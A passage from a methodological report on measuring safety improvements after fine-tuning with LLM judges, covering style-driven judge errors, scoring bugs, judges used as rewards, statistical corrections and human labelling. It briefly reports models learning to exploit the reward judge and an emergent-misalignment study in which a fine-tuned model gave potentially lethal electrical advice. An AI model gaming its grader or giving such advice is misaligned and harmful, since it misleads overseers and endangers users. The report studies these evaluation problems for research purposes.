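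Adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the biased value. For the spurious drop of 7.8 points, with 34% of pairs discordant, a typical interval would run from about −8 to 24 points with 50 prompts and from about 6 to 9 points with 5,000, which excludes the true drop of zero. Lee and colleagues found the same problem for single rates when they simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. With 1,000 test items, the usual 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

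## Evidence that judges err differently after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one behaviour. Along with the intended behaviour, the model tends to pick up the tone, length and format of the training examples, any of which may affect a judge model's scores.

Suppose an angry customer demands a refund that company policy forbids. The baseline model apologises at length and grants it. After fine-tuning on calm replies, the model acknowledges the customer's frustration, refers to the policy and grants the refund anyway. Both replies give in, but the second sounds much more like the steadiness the judge is meant to score.

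### The same content in a different style

To isolate the effect of style, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story, without changing the substance. Human annotators had labelled half of the original responses harmful. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so any change in a judge's verdicts was almost certainly due to style.

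The researchers tested four safety judges. Bulleted lists made little difference, while stories had the largest effect. The table's last column shows how these changes would affect the developer's comparison if the baseline wrote in the original style, the fine-tuned model wrote stories, and the true thrown-off rate stayed at 32.5%.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | False alarms, original → story | Change in measured rate with no real change |
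|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 13-point drop |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 11-point drop |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 7-point drop |
| Llama Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 5-point rise |

With the story style, three of the judges miss more failures and raise fewer false alarms, so their scores would show an improvement even if there were none. Llama Guard's errors shift the other way and would hide part of a real improvement. A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the error from the change in style alone.

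Each of these error rates comes from only 50 responses. The HarmBench judge missed 6 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 18 included none of the original 6, which would make the evidence weakest, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.02. WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also restyled every response completely, whereas fine-tuning might change the style of only some.

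Tone seems to matter even more when researchers ask a judge which response is better overall. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's responses and measured how much its score fell. It fell by 13% when they introduced one important factual error into each response, and by 96% when they had the responses rewritten in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. Across four judges, style ratings had an average correlation of almost 1 with overall ratings, compared with 0.73 for safety ratings.

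Feuer and colleagues gave the judges five criteria, including style, so the judges could legitimately give tone some weight. A judge that only has to decide whether a model gave in has less reason to consider tone. But tone can also affect safety judgments. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

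### Models that stop answering in sentences

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to write coherent text. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four training settings for each combination. They tested a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, 400 in all, on 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard labelled the responses safe or unsafe.

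One of the datasets, ARC, contains multiple-choice science questions with single letters as the training answers. After training on it, some models also answered the safety questions with a single letter. These replies contained no dangerous information, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. The researchers think this happened because such exchanges looked nothing like the classifier's training data.

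At the ARC checkpoints with the best task accuracy, Qwen-4B's rate of unsafe responses had risen from 27% before fine-tuning to 49%, and Qwen-8B's from 7% to 36%. The two Llama models' rates rose by less than two percentage points. The researchers read examples but did not relabel all the responses, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the judge's errors. But across Qwen-4B's checkpoints, the rate rose with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model and is usually high for incoherent text.

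If the fine-tuned model is the incoherent one, false alarms of this kind hide an improvement. They can also create the appearance of one when someone repairs the model. SafeLoRA is a modified training method meant to preserve safety. The most accurate Qwen-4B checkpoint it produced on ARC had an unsafe rate of 6%, 43 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy was one point lower. Some of the difference in unsafe rate may exist only because the checkpoint's replies were coherent enough for Llama Guard to classify correctly.

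A judge that checks for signs of giving in could make the opposite mistake. If the developer's fine-tuned model answered every hostile message with a single letter, it would be useless as an assistant. But it would never agree to anything, so the judge might label all 50 responses "not thrown off", giving a measured rate of zero.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also reached different conclusions with different judges when the text was probably coherent. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, they added a second judge that labels whether a response complies with the request. Llama-1B's rate of unsafe responses fell between the first and the last pass through the data, while its compliance rate rose overall. Both judges could be right, since a model can engage with an unsafe question and still give a safe answer. But a developer who used only one of these judges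 would miss the opposite trend in the other's results.

Judges may also disagree about most of a fine-tuned model's responses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, used three judges to label about 280,000 responses from patched models. All three agreed on only 22% of them. If they had picked yes or no at random, they would have agreed on about 25%. Some of the tests may have allowed more than two labels, and two of the judges were fairly small models, so this is probably an extreme case.

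### A scoring fault worth 29.8 points

The largest false gain came from a rule-based scorer. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and asked them to end each multiple-choice answer with a line stating the chosen letter. Their scoring program recorded the last option mentioned anywhere in the response, whether or not it was on that line. If a model chose the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, the program could record one of the wrong options.

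This fault penalised models that wrote long explanations, and on one set of questions it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the program look for the requested line first.

A judge model would be unlikely to make this particular mistake, because it can usually tell which answer a response settles on. But if fine-tuning changes how a model writes, any scoring fault that depends on the writing, including a judge's, will affect the original and fine-tuned models differently. A statistically significant gain can still be false, as this one was at 18 standard errors from zero.

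The same project had a similar problem with a judge model, which graded the models' Greek grammar before and after fine-tuning. A bug had left a stray marker at the start of some correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the judge marked them wrong because of it. The model's grammar seemed to have become worse. After the researchers fixed the bug and ran the judge again, the result was an improvement from 32 correct answers out of 57 to 40 out of 58. (With so few answers, this improvement could itself be chance.)

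Repeating the training doesn't expose such faults either. All twelve fine-tuned models in one comparison did worse than the baseline on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the baseline. Their common sense had not declined. All twelve training runs had reproduced the same measurement problem, which appeared only when the models reasoned at length.

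### Re-reading responses labelled misaligned

False alarms also complicated a search for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. To test whether ordinary training data could cause this, one team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on datasets that included fiction, customer support and database queries. They asked each resulting model 48 questions, 15 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. Several of the models appeared misaligned.

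The team read the responses behind this result and found that many showed habits from the training data. The fiction model answered a serious question about scuba diving in a rambling literary style, and some models replied to ordinary questions with database code. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, and the team attributed this error to a lack of knowledge.

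Whether GPT-4o was wrong about these responses depends on the purpose of the test. The advice about the outlet could kill someone, so a developer measuring harm should count it. It is a false alarm only if the test is meant to show whether the model's character has changed. That was the team's purpose, so they described the training data to the judge and told it to disregard habits that came directly from that data. The measured rates of misalignment fell, leaving only traces in the models trained on fiction and finance.

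In the developer's comparison, false alarms like these would hide an improvement, because only the fine-tuned model has the new behaviors. But if the judge gets special instructions for the fine-tuned model, as in the team's solution, it no longer holds both models to the same standard, and it may stop penalizing real failures along with the harmless oddities.

New instructions had a large effect in that case, but judges don't always follow them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of what counts as unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. Most of the judges correctly applied an invented rule that only ball sports were unsafe, so the difficulty seems to be that the altered definitions conflicted with what they had already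 learned about safety. Calling the two categories 1 and 2, instead of safe and unsafe, more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed.

A judge model may be less biased when scoring whether a response gives in to a user than when scoring safety. Still, a developer who tells the judge to ignore tone should check that it does, for instance by rewriting a few responses in a different tone and seeing whether the verdicts change.

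### Judges that helped to train the model

In all these cases, the judge's errors shifted by accident. If the developer also used the judge during training, fine-tuning may steer the model towards the responses that the judge scores wrongly.

Suppose the developer collects 1,000 of the baseline's responses, discards the ones the judge labels thrown off, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the true failure rate is 32.5% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the judge would on average keep 607.5 good responses and 32.5 failures. About 5% of the training examples would be failures the judge had missed. If the model learned to imitate these examples perfectly and the judge always made the same mistakes, the judge would find no failures in the fine-tuned model's responses. The measured drop would be 36 points and the true drop 27. If the judge's mistakes were random,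 it would measure a drop of only 22 points.

A developer can also use the judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score well. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied what models learn from the judge in 814 training runs that taught them to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind, but this loss didn't show in its overall accuracy or abstention rate.

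However, when a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it only for that question. Consistent mistakes about a whole type of response are therefore more dangerous for a before-and-after comparison than scattered ones. For example, a judge that always mistakes apologies for giving in could train the model to stop apologising without making it any firmer.

A judge used in training can pass on its preferences as well as its mistakes to the model being trained. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared training with two reward judges, one from the Claude Sonnet family and one from Qwen. The Claude judge rewarded longer responses, and the model trained with it hit the length limit more often than the model trained with the Qwen judge.

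Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the held-out examples. Scores on those examples rose, which is evidence that the model had not just memorised its training prompts. But they could also have risen because the model had learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of humans or other judges. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o as the reward judge and to score one of the tests. The researchers warn that a weaker reward judge might mislead the model during training by accepting long, wrong answers.

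Using a different judge for the final test helps less if it is closely related to a training judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one of the training judges was GPT-OSS-20B, and the external judge for the final test was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family. The larger model may well catch mistakes that the smaller one misses, but the two could share some preferences.

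The training data can create a similar link. Judges often favour text that resembles their own, a tendency known as self-preference, so a model fine-tuned on a judge's writing may get better scores from that judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning copies of the same pretrained models on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and then using these three models as judges. The judges tended to favour the copies trained on their own responses. If a developer has GPT-4o write the training examples and then uses it as the judge, part of the measured improvement could therefore come from the shared style.

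This can happen even without a judge. For the Greek models, the researchers used the same commercial model family to generate training examples and translate maths problems for the test. The baseline scored 4.9 points lower on the machine-translated problems than on 250 human-translated ones, while three fine-tuned models scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine-translated problems. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had adapted the models to that family's style of Greek. With the machine translations included, one fine-tuned model appeared to beat the baseline by 0.6 points, but on the human translations alone it trailed by 1.1.

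Real gains can still appear when a different judge scores the models. *How2Everything* (2026) reports how three models' scores for writing practical instructions changed after reinforcement learning. The project's own judge measured gains of 10.1 to 13.2 points, GPT-5 measured 8.8 to 11.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured 6.8 to 9.2. Five of the six external estimates were smaller than the project's own, as one would expect if training had partly tailored the models' answers to its judge. But the judges also differed in strictness before training. Gemini initially scored Qwen3-4B at 15.7, compared with 30.3 from the project's judge, and the model's relative improvement was larger by Gemini's scores (59% compared with 44%).

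In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the three researchers checked the evaluation judge by rating 150 responses themselves, without knowing which model or training stage had produced them. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. Hiding the training stage kept the raters from favouring later versions, but 150 responses spread over 11 models are too few to show whether the judge's errors changed during training.

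### Judge accuracy on different models' responses

Nine of the studies in this section examine how judges' errors depend on the responses they score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the Greek project, the emergent misalignment team and *How2Everything* compared models with their own fine-tuned versions and identified possible errors by reading responses, correcting the scoring method or adding other judges. Two studies, one by Eiras and colleagues and one by Feuer and colleagues, restyled existing responses. *Preference Leakage* compared models fine-tuned from the same starting point. The remaining two studies measured judges' accuracy against human labels on responses from different models, so they may overstate the effect of fine-tuning, as may Fiedler's comparison.

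The first of these, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 responses. The responses came from four models given 100 harmful requests, both directly and with each of four kinds of attack. In a balanced subset, half of the responses from each model under each condition were harmful, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

The judges' accuracy depended on both the model and the condition. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. With an average of about 137 such responses for each model and condition, this gap is about twice its standard error. The researchers also chose it as an example from many combinations, so its exact size is not reliable. Adjusting the judges' thresholds wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge scored a harmful response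 higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the condition.

These accuracies are far lower than a developer should expect on ordinary responses. To save labelling effort, the researchers had humans label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and by their counts only 1,437 of the 6,642 were actually harmful. This selection removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. It also means the study can't show how often judges miss failures that the first judge also missed. The researchers did not test models trained to resist attacks. They note that one such method trains models to produce meaningless text in response to harmful requests, which could make judging even harder.

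The second study, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found a smaller shift that could still matter. It checked a hate-speech judge against human labels on about 7,800 responses from older models and 900 from newer ones. The judge caught about 92% of the hateful responses in both groups. Its precision, the share of its "hate" labels that were correct, fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79, but hateful responses were also rarer among the newer models, which lowers precision by itself. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply that the judge's specificity, the share of non-hateful responses it labeled correctly, rose from about 0.82 to 0.91.

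The same shift between the developer's baseline and fine-tuned model would produce a drop of about 6 points even if behaviour had not changed. However, part of the shift may come from the human labels, because the older responses already had labels and the researchers had the newer ones labelled separately.

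## Correcting the comparison with human labels and further judges

If people label some of the same responses as the judge, the developer can estimate how often the judge errs on each model's responses and correct the measured drop. Statisticians have developed several formulas for this, but some can make a comparison worse. With as few as 50 prompts, having people label every response usually makes more sense.

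### Choosing which responses to label

A calibration set contains responses that have both a human label and a judge verdict. It needs responses from both the baseline and the fine-tuned model, because with labels for the baseline alone the developer can't tell whether the judge makes different errors on the fine-tuned model's responses. If the labellers read both models' responses to the same prompts, the developer can also compare the models' human labels prompt by prompt.

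The labellers should not know which model wrote a reply, since someone who hopes the fine-tuning worked may judge the fine-tuned model's borderline replies more kindly. The developer should shuffle the replies, remove model names and hide the judge's verdicts, which could also sway the labellers. Even then, a labeller may guess after a few dozen replies that the calm ones all come from the same model.

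The developer should choose the responses for human labelling at random. When failures are rare, labelling equal numbers of flagged and cleared responses finds more of them, but it distorts the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the fine-tuned model fails 10% of the time, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and people label 50 responses that the judge flagged and 50 that it cleared. They would find about 25 failures among the flagged responses and fewer than one among the cleared ones. The judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 66%. To correct this, the developer can weight the two groups by their shares of all responses, here 18% and 82%.

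Labels on older responses can't replace labels on the new model's responses. Some monitoring tools regularly re-score a fixed set of labelled responses to check whether the judge has changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that this check can't detect errors that arise because a new model writes differently.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the measured rate to the true one:

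corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

Lee and colleagues apply this correction to judge models. Suppose the labellers find 50 failures and 50 good responses, and the judge classified 45 of each correctly. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.90, and J (their sum minus 1) is 0.80. The correction gives the rates worked out earlier, 32.5% and 10%, a drop of 22.5 points.

These error rates are themselves estimates, and the confidence interval has to allow for that. If p is the measured rate on n prompts, t is the corrected rate, and the calibration set contains m₁ failures and m₀ good responses, the squared standard error is

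[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The baseline's standard error rises from 6.8 to 9.4 points. Most of the increase comes from dividing the variance by J², which would raise the standard error to 8.5 points even if the developer knew the error rates exactly. With a J of 0.40, the variance would become more than six times as large. Lee and colleagues also add a few artificial observations to make the interval more reliable in small samples. Their method gives intervals of 14–51% for the baseline and 0–27% for the fine-tuned model, compared with Wilson intervals of 24–50% and 10–31% for the uncorrected rates.

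If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the corrected drop is the measured drop divided by J. The corrected drop has a standard error of 9.9 points and an interval from about 3 to 42 points. The correction increases the estimated improvement but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it, because the uncertainty grows with the estimate.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model reduces precision further. With 50 failures and 50 good responses from each model, the interval runs from about 0 to 45 points. Those 200 labels are twice the number of responses in the developer's test. Finding 50 failures by a model that fails 10% of the time would also take about 500 random responses.

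### Reusing the baseline's error rates

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test set, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer may therefore be inclined to label the baseline's responses once and apply the same correction to every later version.

But if fine-tuning changes the judge's errors, the correction magnifies the resulting bias. In the earlier example of a model that opens with a firm disagreement before giving in, dividing by the baseline's J of 0.80 increases the spurious drop from 7.8 to 9.8 points.

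Li proves this in general and measures the effect on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using 250 programming tasks and three judges. Automated tests of the code showed which attempts had succeeded. The judges' raw verdicts misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points, and correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased that error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase may be noise, because dividing by an estimated J also magnifies errors in that estimate. In many of the pairs, the two versions also used different underlying models, which may change the judge's errors more than fine-tuning would.

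### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the human labels as its starting point and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

human rate on labelled responses + w × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

The same formula works for a drop. Suppose the developer expands the test to 1,000 prompts and people label both models' responses to 100 of them. The human labels show a drop of 20 points on those 100 prompts, while the judge measures a drop of 16 points on the same prompts and 18 on the other 900. This suggests that the labelled prompts happened to show a slightly smaller drop than the rest. With a weight w of 0.47, the estimated drop is 20 + 0.47 × (18 − 16), or about 20.9 points.

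If the people labelled a random sample, the judge's bias is on average the same in both of its measurements and cancels when we subtract them. The choice of w therefore affects only the precision. For a single rate, the best value is

w = J × t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p)) × n/(n + m)

where m is the number of labelled responses and n the number of unlabelled ones. As J approaches zero, so does w, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so its estimates become wildly unstable with a poor judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI also has a smaller variance in large samples.

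The cancellation works only if the human labels are for outputs of the model under evaluation. Fiedler considers a developer who has human labels only for the baseline. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the difference between its rates for the two models is J times the true difference. Recovering the full difference requires setting w to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same problems.

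Lee and colleagues object that PPI becomes biased when the failure rate differs between the calibration set and the test set. In their simulations, test accuracy was 50% while calibration accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. This matters if the labels come from an old dataset. A developer who draws a random sample from each model's test responses avoids the problem, so PPI++ is the better choice for most before-and-after comparisons.

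### A comparison that the correction made worse

Fiedler tried these methods on the biology comparison described earlier, in which two judges ranked Gemma 3 12B below the less accurate Qwen 2.5 7B, and on maths questions from the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro. He used a third of the questions for calibration and estimated the models' accuracy on the rest. For the shared correction, he measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. The separate correction needed twice as many labels because it used labels for both models. For PPI++, he labelled both models' answers to half of the calibration questions, so it used the same number of labels as the shared correction.

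The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Biology, judged by Mistral Large | Biology, judged by Gemma 4 31B | Maths, judged by Mistral Large | Maths, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
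| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the shared correction made the error in the raw verdicts much larger. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. The separate correction gave an interval too wide to favour either model, which is the only reason it did not confidently favour the wrong one. The judge's J on Gemma 3's answers was 0.09, so its verdicts on them contained almost no information.

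PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true value. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval narrowly excluded the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to between 9.0 and 19.5 points but barely changed the estimate. The error may be due to chance. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, and both judges' estimates used the same split of the questions, so an unlucky split would have affected both.

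In maths, the two models were practically tied, but the raw verdicts showed a statistically significant difference with either judge. The shared correction made that difference larger. Only the methods with separate labels for each model gave intervals that included the true difference.

### Checking the judge before correcting its verdicts

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. In biology, both judges clearly failed this check. For Mistral Large, J was 0.29 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's (interval 0.13 to 0.46).

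Passing the check is not enough. In the maths results, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still produced a false lead. Even with about 430 labelled answers from each model, these intervals extended 0.11 to 0.13 on either side of the estimate. A developer with 50 or 100 labels per model could easily miss a shift large enough to matter.

Comparing J alone can also miss the shifts that are most dangerous in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and its specificity rises from 0.90 to 1.00. J stays at 0.80, but if the true rate stays at 32.5%, the measured rate drops from 36% to 26%, a spurious improvement of 10 points. The developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This would have helped in Fiedler's maths comparison, where Mistral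 Large accepted 89% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 95% of Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

A judge can get the comparison right and still be unreliable. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The errors happened to cancel, so the raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. Fiedler treats his checks as warning signs and advises developers to weaken their claims when the checks look bad, instead of searching for a correction that gives a better result.

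### How many labels are enough?

The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the drop a developer would measure with 1,000 prompts when people label both models' responses to a random subset. It assumes that the true rates are 32.5% and 10%, that a quarter of the prompts are truly discordant, and that the judge errs independently on the two responses to each prompt.

| Labels per model | Human labels only | PPI++, sensitivity and specificity 0.90 | PPI++, sensitivity and specificity 0.80 | Separate Rogan–Gladen, sensitivity and specificity 0.90 |
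|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.4 | ±9.6 | ±11.2 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±8.8 | ±6.9 | ±8.0 | ±11.2 |
| 200 | ±6.2 | ±5.1 | ±5.7 | ±8.5 |

With human labels alone, 50 labels per model give an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 19 points. The detectable drop is about 14 points with 100 labels and about 10 with 200. Adding the better judge's verdicts to 50 labels per model gives about the same precision as 83 labels per model without a judge.

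The separate Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. With 50 labels per model, it is probably even worse than the table suggests, because only about five of the fine-tuned model's labelled responses would be failures. Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can bring the interval for a single score below 10 points, but the corrected score in their example is zero, so the interval can't extend below zero. With the same judge and a measured score of 50%, the interval would be about 21 points wide.

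Li notes that PPI can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − r²) labels, however many responses the judge labels. Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones or, when comparing two models, between the changes in those scores from one model to the other. For the better judge in the table, the limit is about 1.7. The gain in Li's own data was much smaller. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

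Other studies found moderate benefits or none. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test in which the judge was wrong by about 13 points on average. PPI-based methods removed the bias and gave intervals 16–20% narrower than those from human labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judge scores with workers' ratings and found that the corrected estimates were typically no more precise than those from the human ratings alone. The judge's scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in those ratings, so even an ideal linear correction could have reduced the standard error by only about 4%.

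A corrected average that matches the human average is not evidence that the judge is useful. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 100 human labels were enough to close a gap of about 0.7 points between a judge's average score and the human average, but reporting the average of those labels would have closed it too.

### When to label everything by hand

Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly on test responses, assuming the judge can label an unlimited number of responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise at all. At 0.90, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%, a range that includes the developer's baseline rate but not the fine-tuned model's.

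None of the seven judges the researchers placed on this scale met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Correcting a fairly good judge's verdicts with only a few human labels can also make the results worse. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six models correctly in 86% of random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, but this fell to 46% after a correction based on a tenth of the data. When the researchers used 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected verdicts ranked the models correctly in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw ones.

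With 50 prompts, the developer has only 100 responses to label, which would take one person less than three and a half hours at two minutes each. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, the human labels might show 16 failures before fine-tuning and 5 after it, with 12 prompts fixed and 1 new failure. The exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.049 for the judge's verdicts, and the Bonett–Price interval for the drop in failure rate would run from about 8 to 35 points.

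Having people label every response would make the result clearer by removing the judge's mistakes. If the test has thousands of responses, it is more realistic to label a random sample from both models and use PPI++.

### Adding a second judge or a panel

Running a second judge on the same responses costs little. If one judge measures a drop of 18 points and the other a drop of 3, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the developer should read the responses they scored differently.

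Agreement is much weaker evidence, because judges often make the same mistakes. If both judges ignore everything after the fine-tuned model's firm opening, both will report the same spurious drop. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. About half of these shared mistakes involved wrongly choosing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

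A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of k is worth, given the average correlation c between their errors:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

For the nine judges, the correlation c was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. If further judges had the same correlation, adding them could raise this to only about 2.6, however many were added. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and a unanimous vote carried no more weight than that. Using judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, did not remove the shared errors.

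People should therefore label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Labeling only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that all the judges make.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used both additional judges and human labels. They altered models' internal activations to push their answers off topic, then measured how often a model explicitly started again and gave a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of its responses and the four smaller models in fewer than 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the responses, and four other judges regraded 1,000 of them. The judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt, and all five found that Llama-3.3-70B recovered most often. The sample deliberately included every response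 with more than one attempt, so it could confirm the ranking but not the rates. The gap between the models was also large, so the ranking might be less stable if the models were closer.

Human labels revealed a more serious problem with another judge from the same project. The researchers wanted to detect models that returned to the topic without saying so, and had a judge rate each response from 0 to 10 for signs of recovery. A person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The person's ratings averaged only 3.3 for the responses the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of these responses had never gone off topic, and the judge had mistaken a normal answer for a recovery. The researchers based no quantitative claims on this judge. Forty labels would be too few to correct a measured drop precisely, but they were enough to show that the judge was measuring the wrong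 thing.

### Mistakes in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, an assumption that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Labellers' mistakes affect the result in the same way as a judge's. If people mislabel 5% of the failures and 5% of the good responses, their J is 0.90, and a true drop of 22.5 points would on average appear as a drop of about 20.

The labellers' mistakes matter more when the developer uses the labels to assess the judge. Suppose the fine-tuned model has 10 failures in 100 responses. On average, the labellers would correctly mark 9.5 of them and wrongly mark 4.5 other responses as failures. If the judge errs independently of the labellers, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, it would flag only 9 of these 14 supposed failures, so its sensitivity would appear to be 64%. On the baseline, which has more real failures, its sensitivity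 would appear to be 82%. The developer would conclude that the judge had become worse at catching failures after fine-tuning, although its true error rates had not changed.

A second person should therefore label at least some of the responses independently. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on 5% of responses, they will disagree on about 10%, and a third person can settle those cases. Rechecking only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdicts would make the judge look more accurate than it is, because it would correct some human errors but leave those that the judge shares.

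Two labellers can also agree on a wrong label. A reply that politely cites company policy and then grants the forbidden refund could fool a hurried reader as easily as a judge model. Li cites earlier research in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. The labelling instructions should therefore require labellers to check what the assistant finally agreed to do, whatever its tone.

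## How published fine-tuning studies handled these problems

Researchers who fine-tune models to behave better face the same choices as the developer with 50 prompts, usually with more resources. In four of the five 2026 papers examined here, the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance. It is harder to tell what the scores measured and which prompts the results apply to.

### Calmer wording or better behaviour

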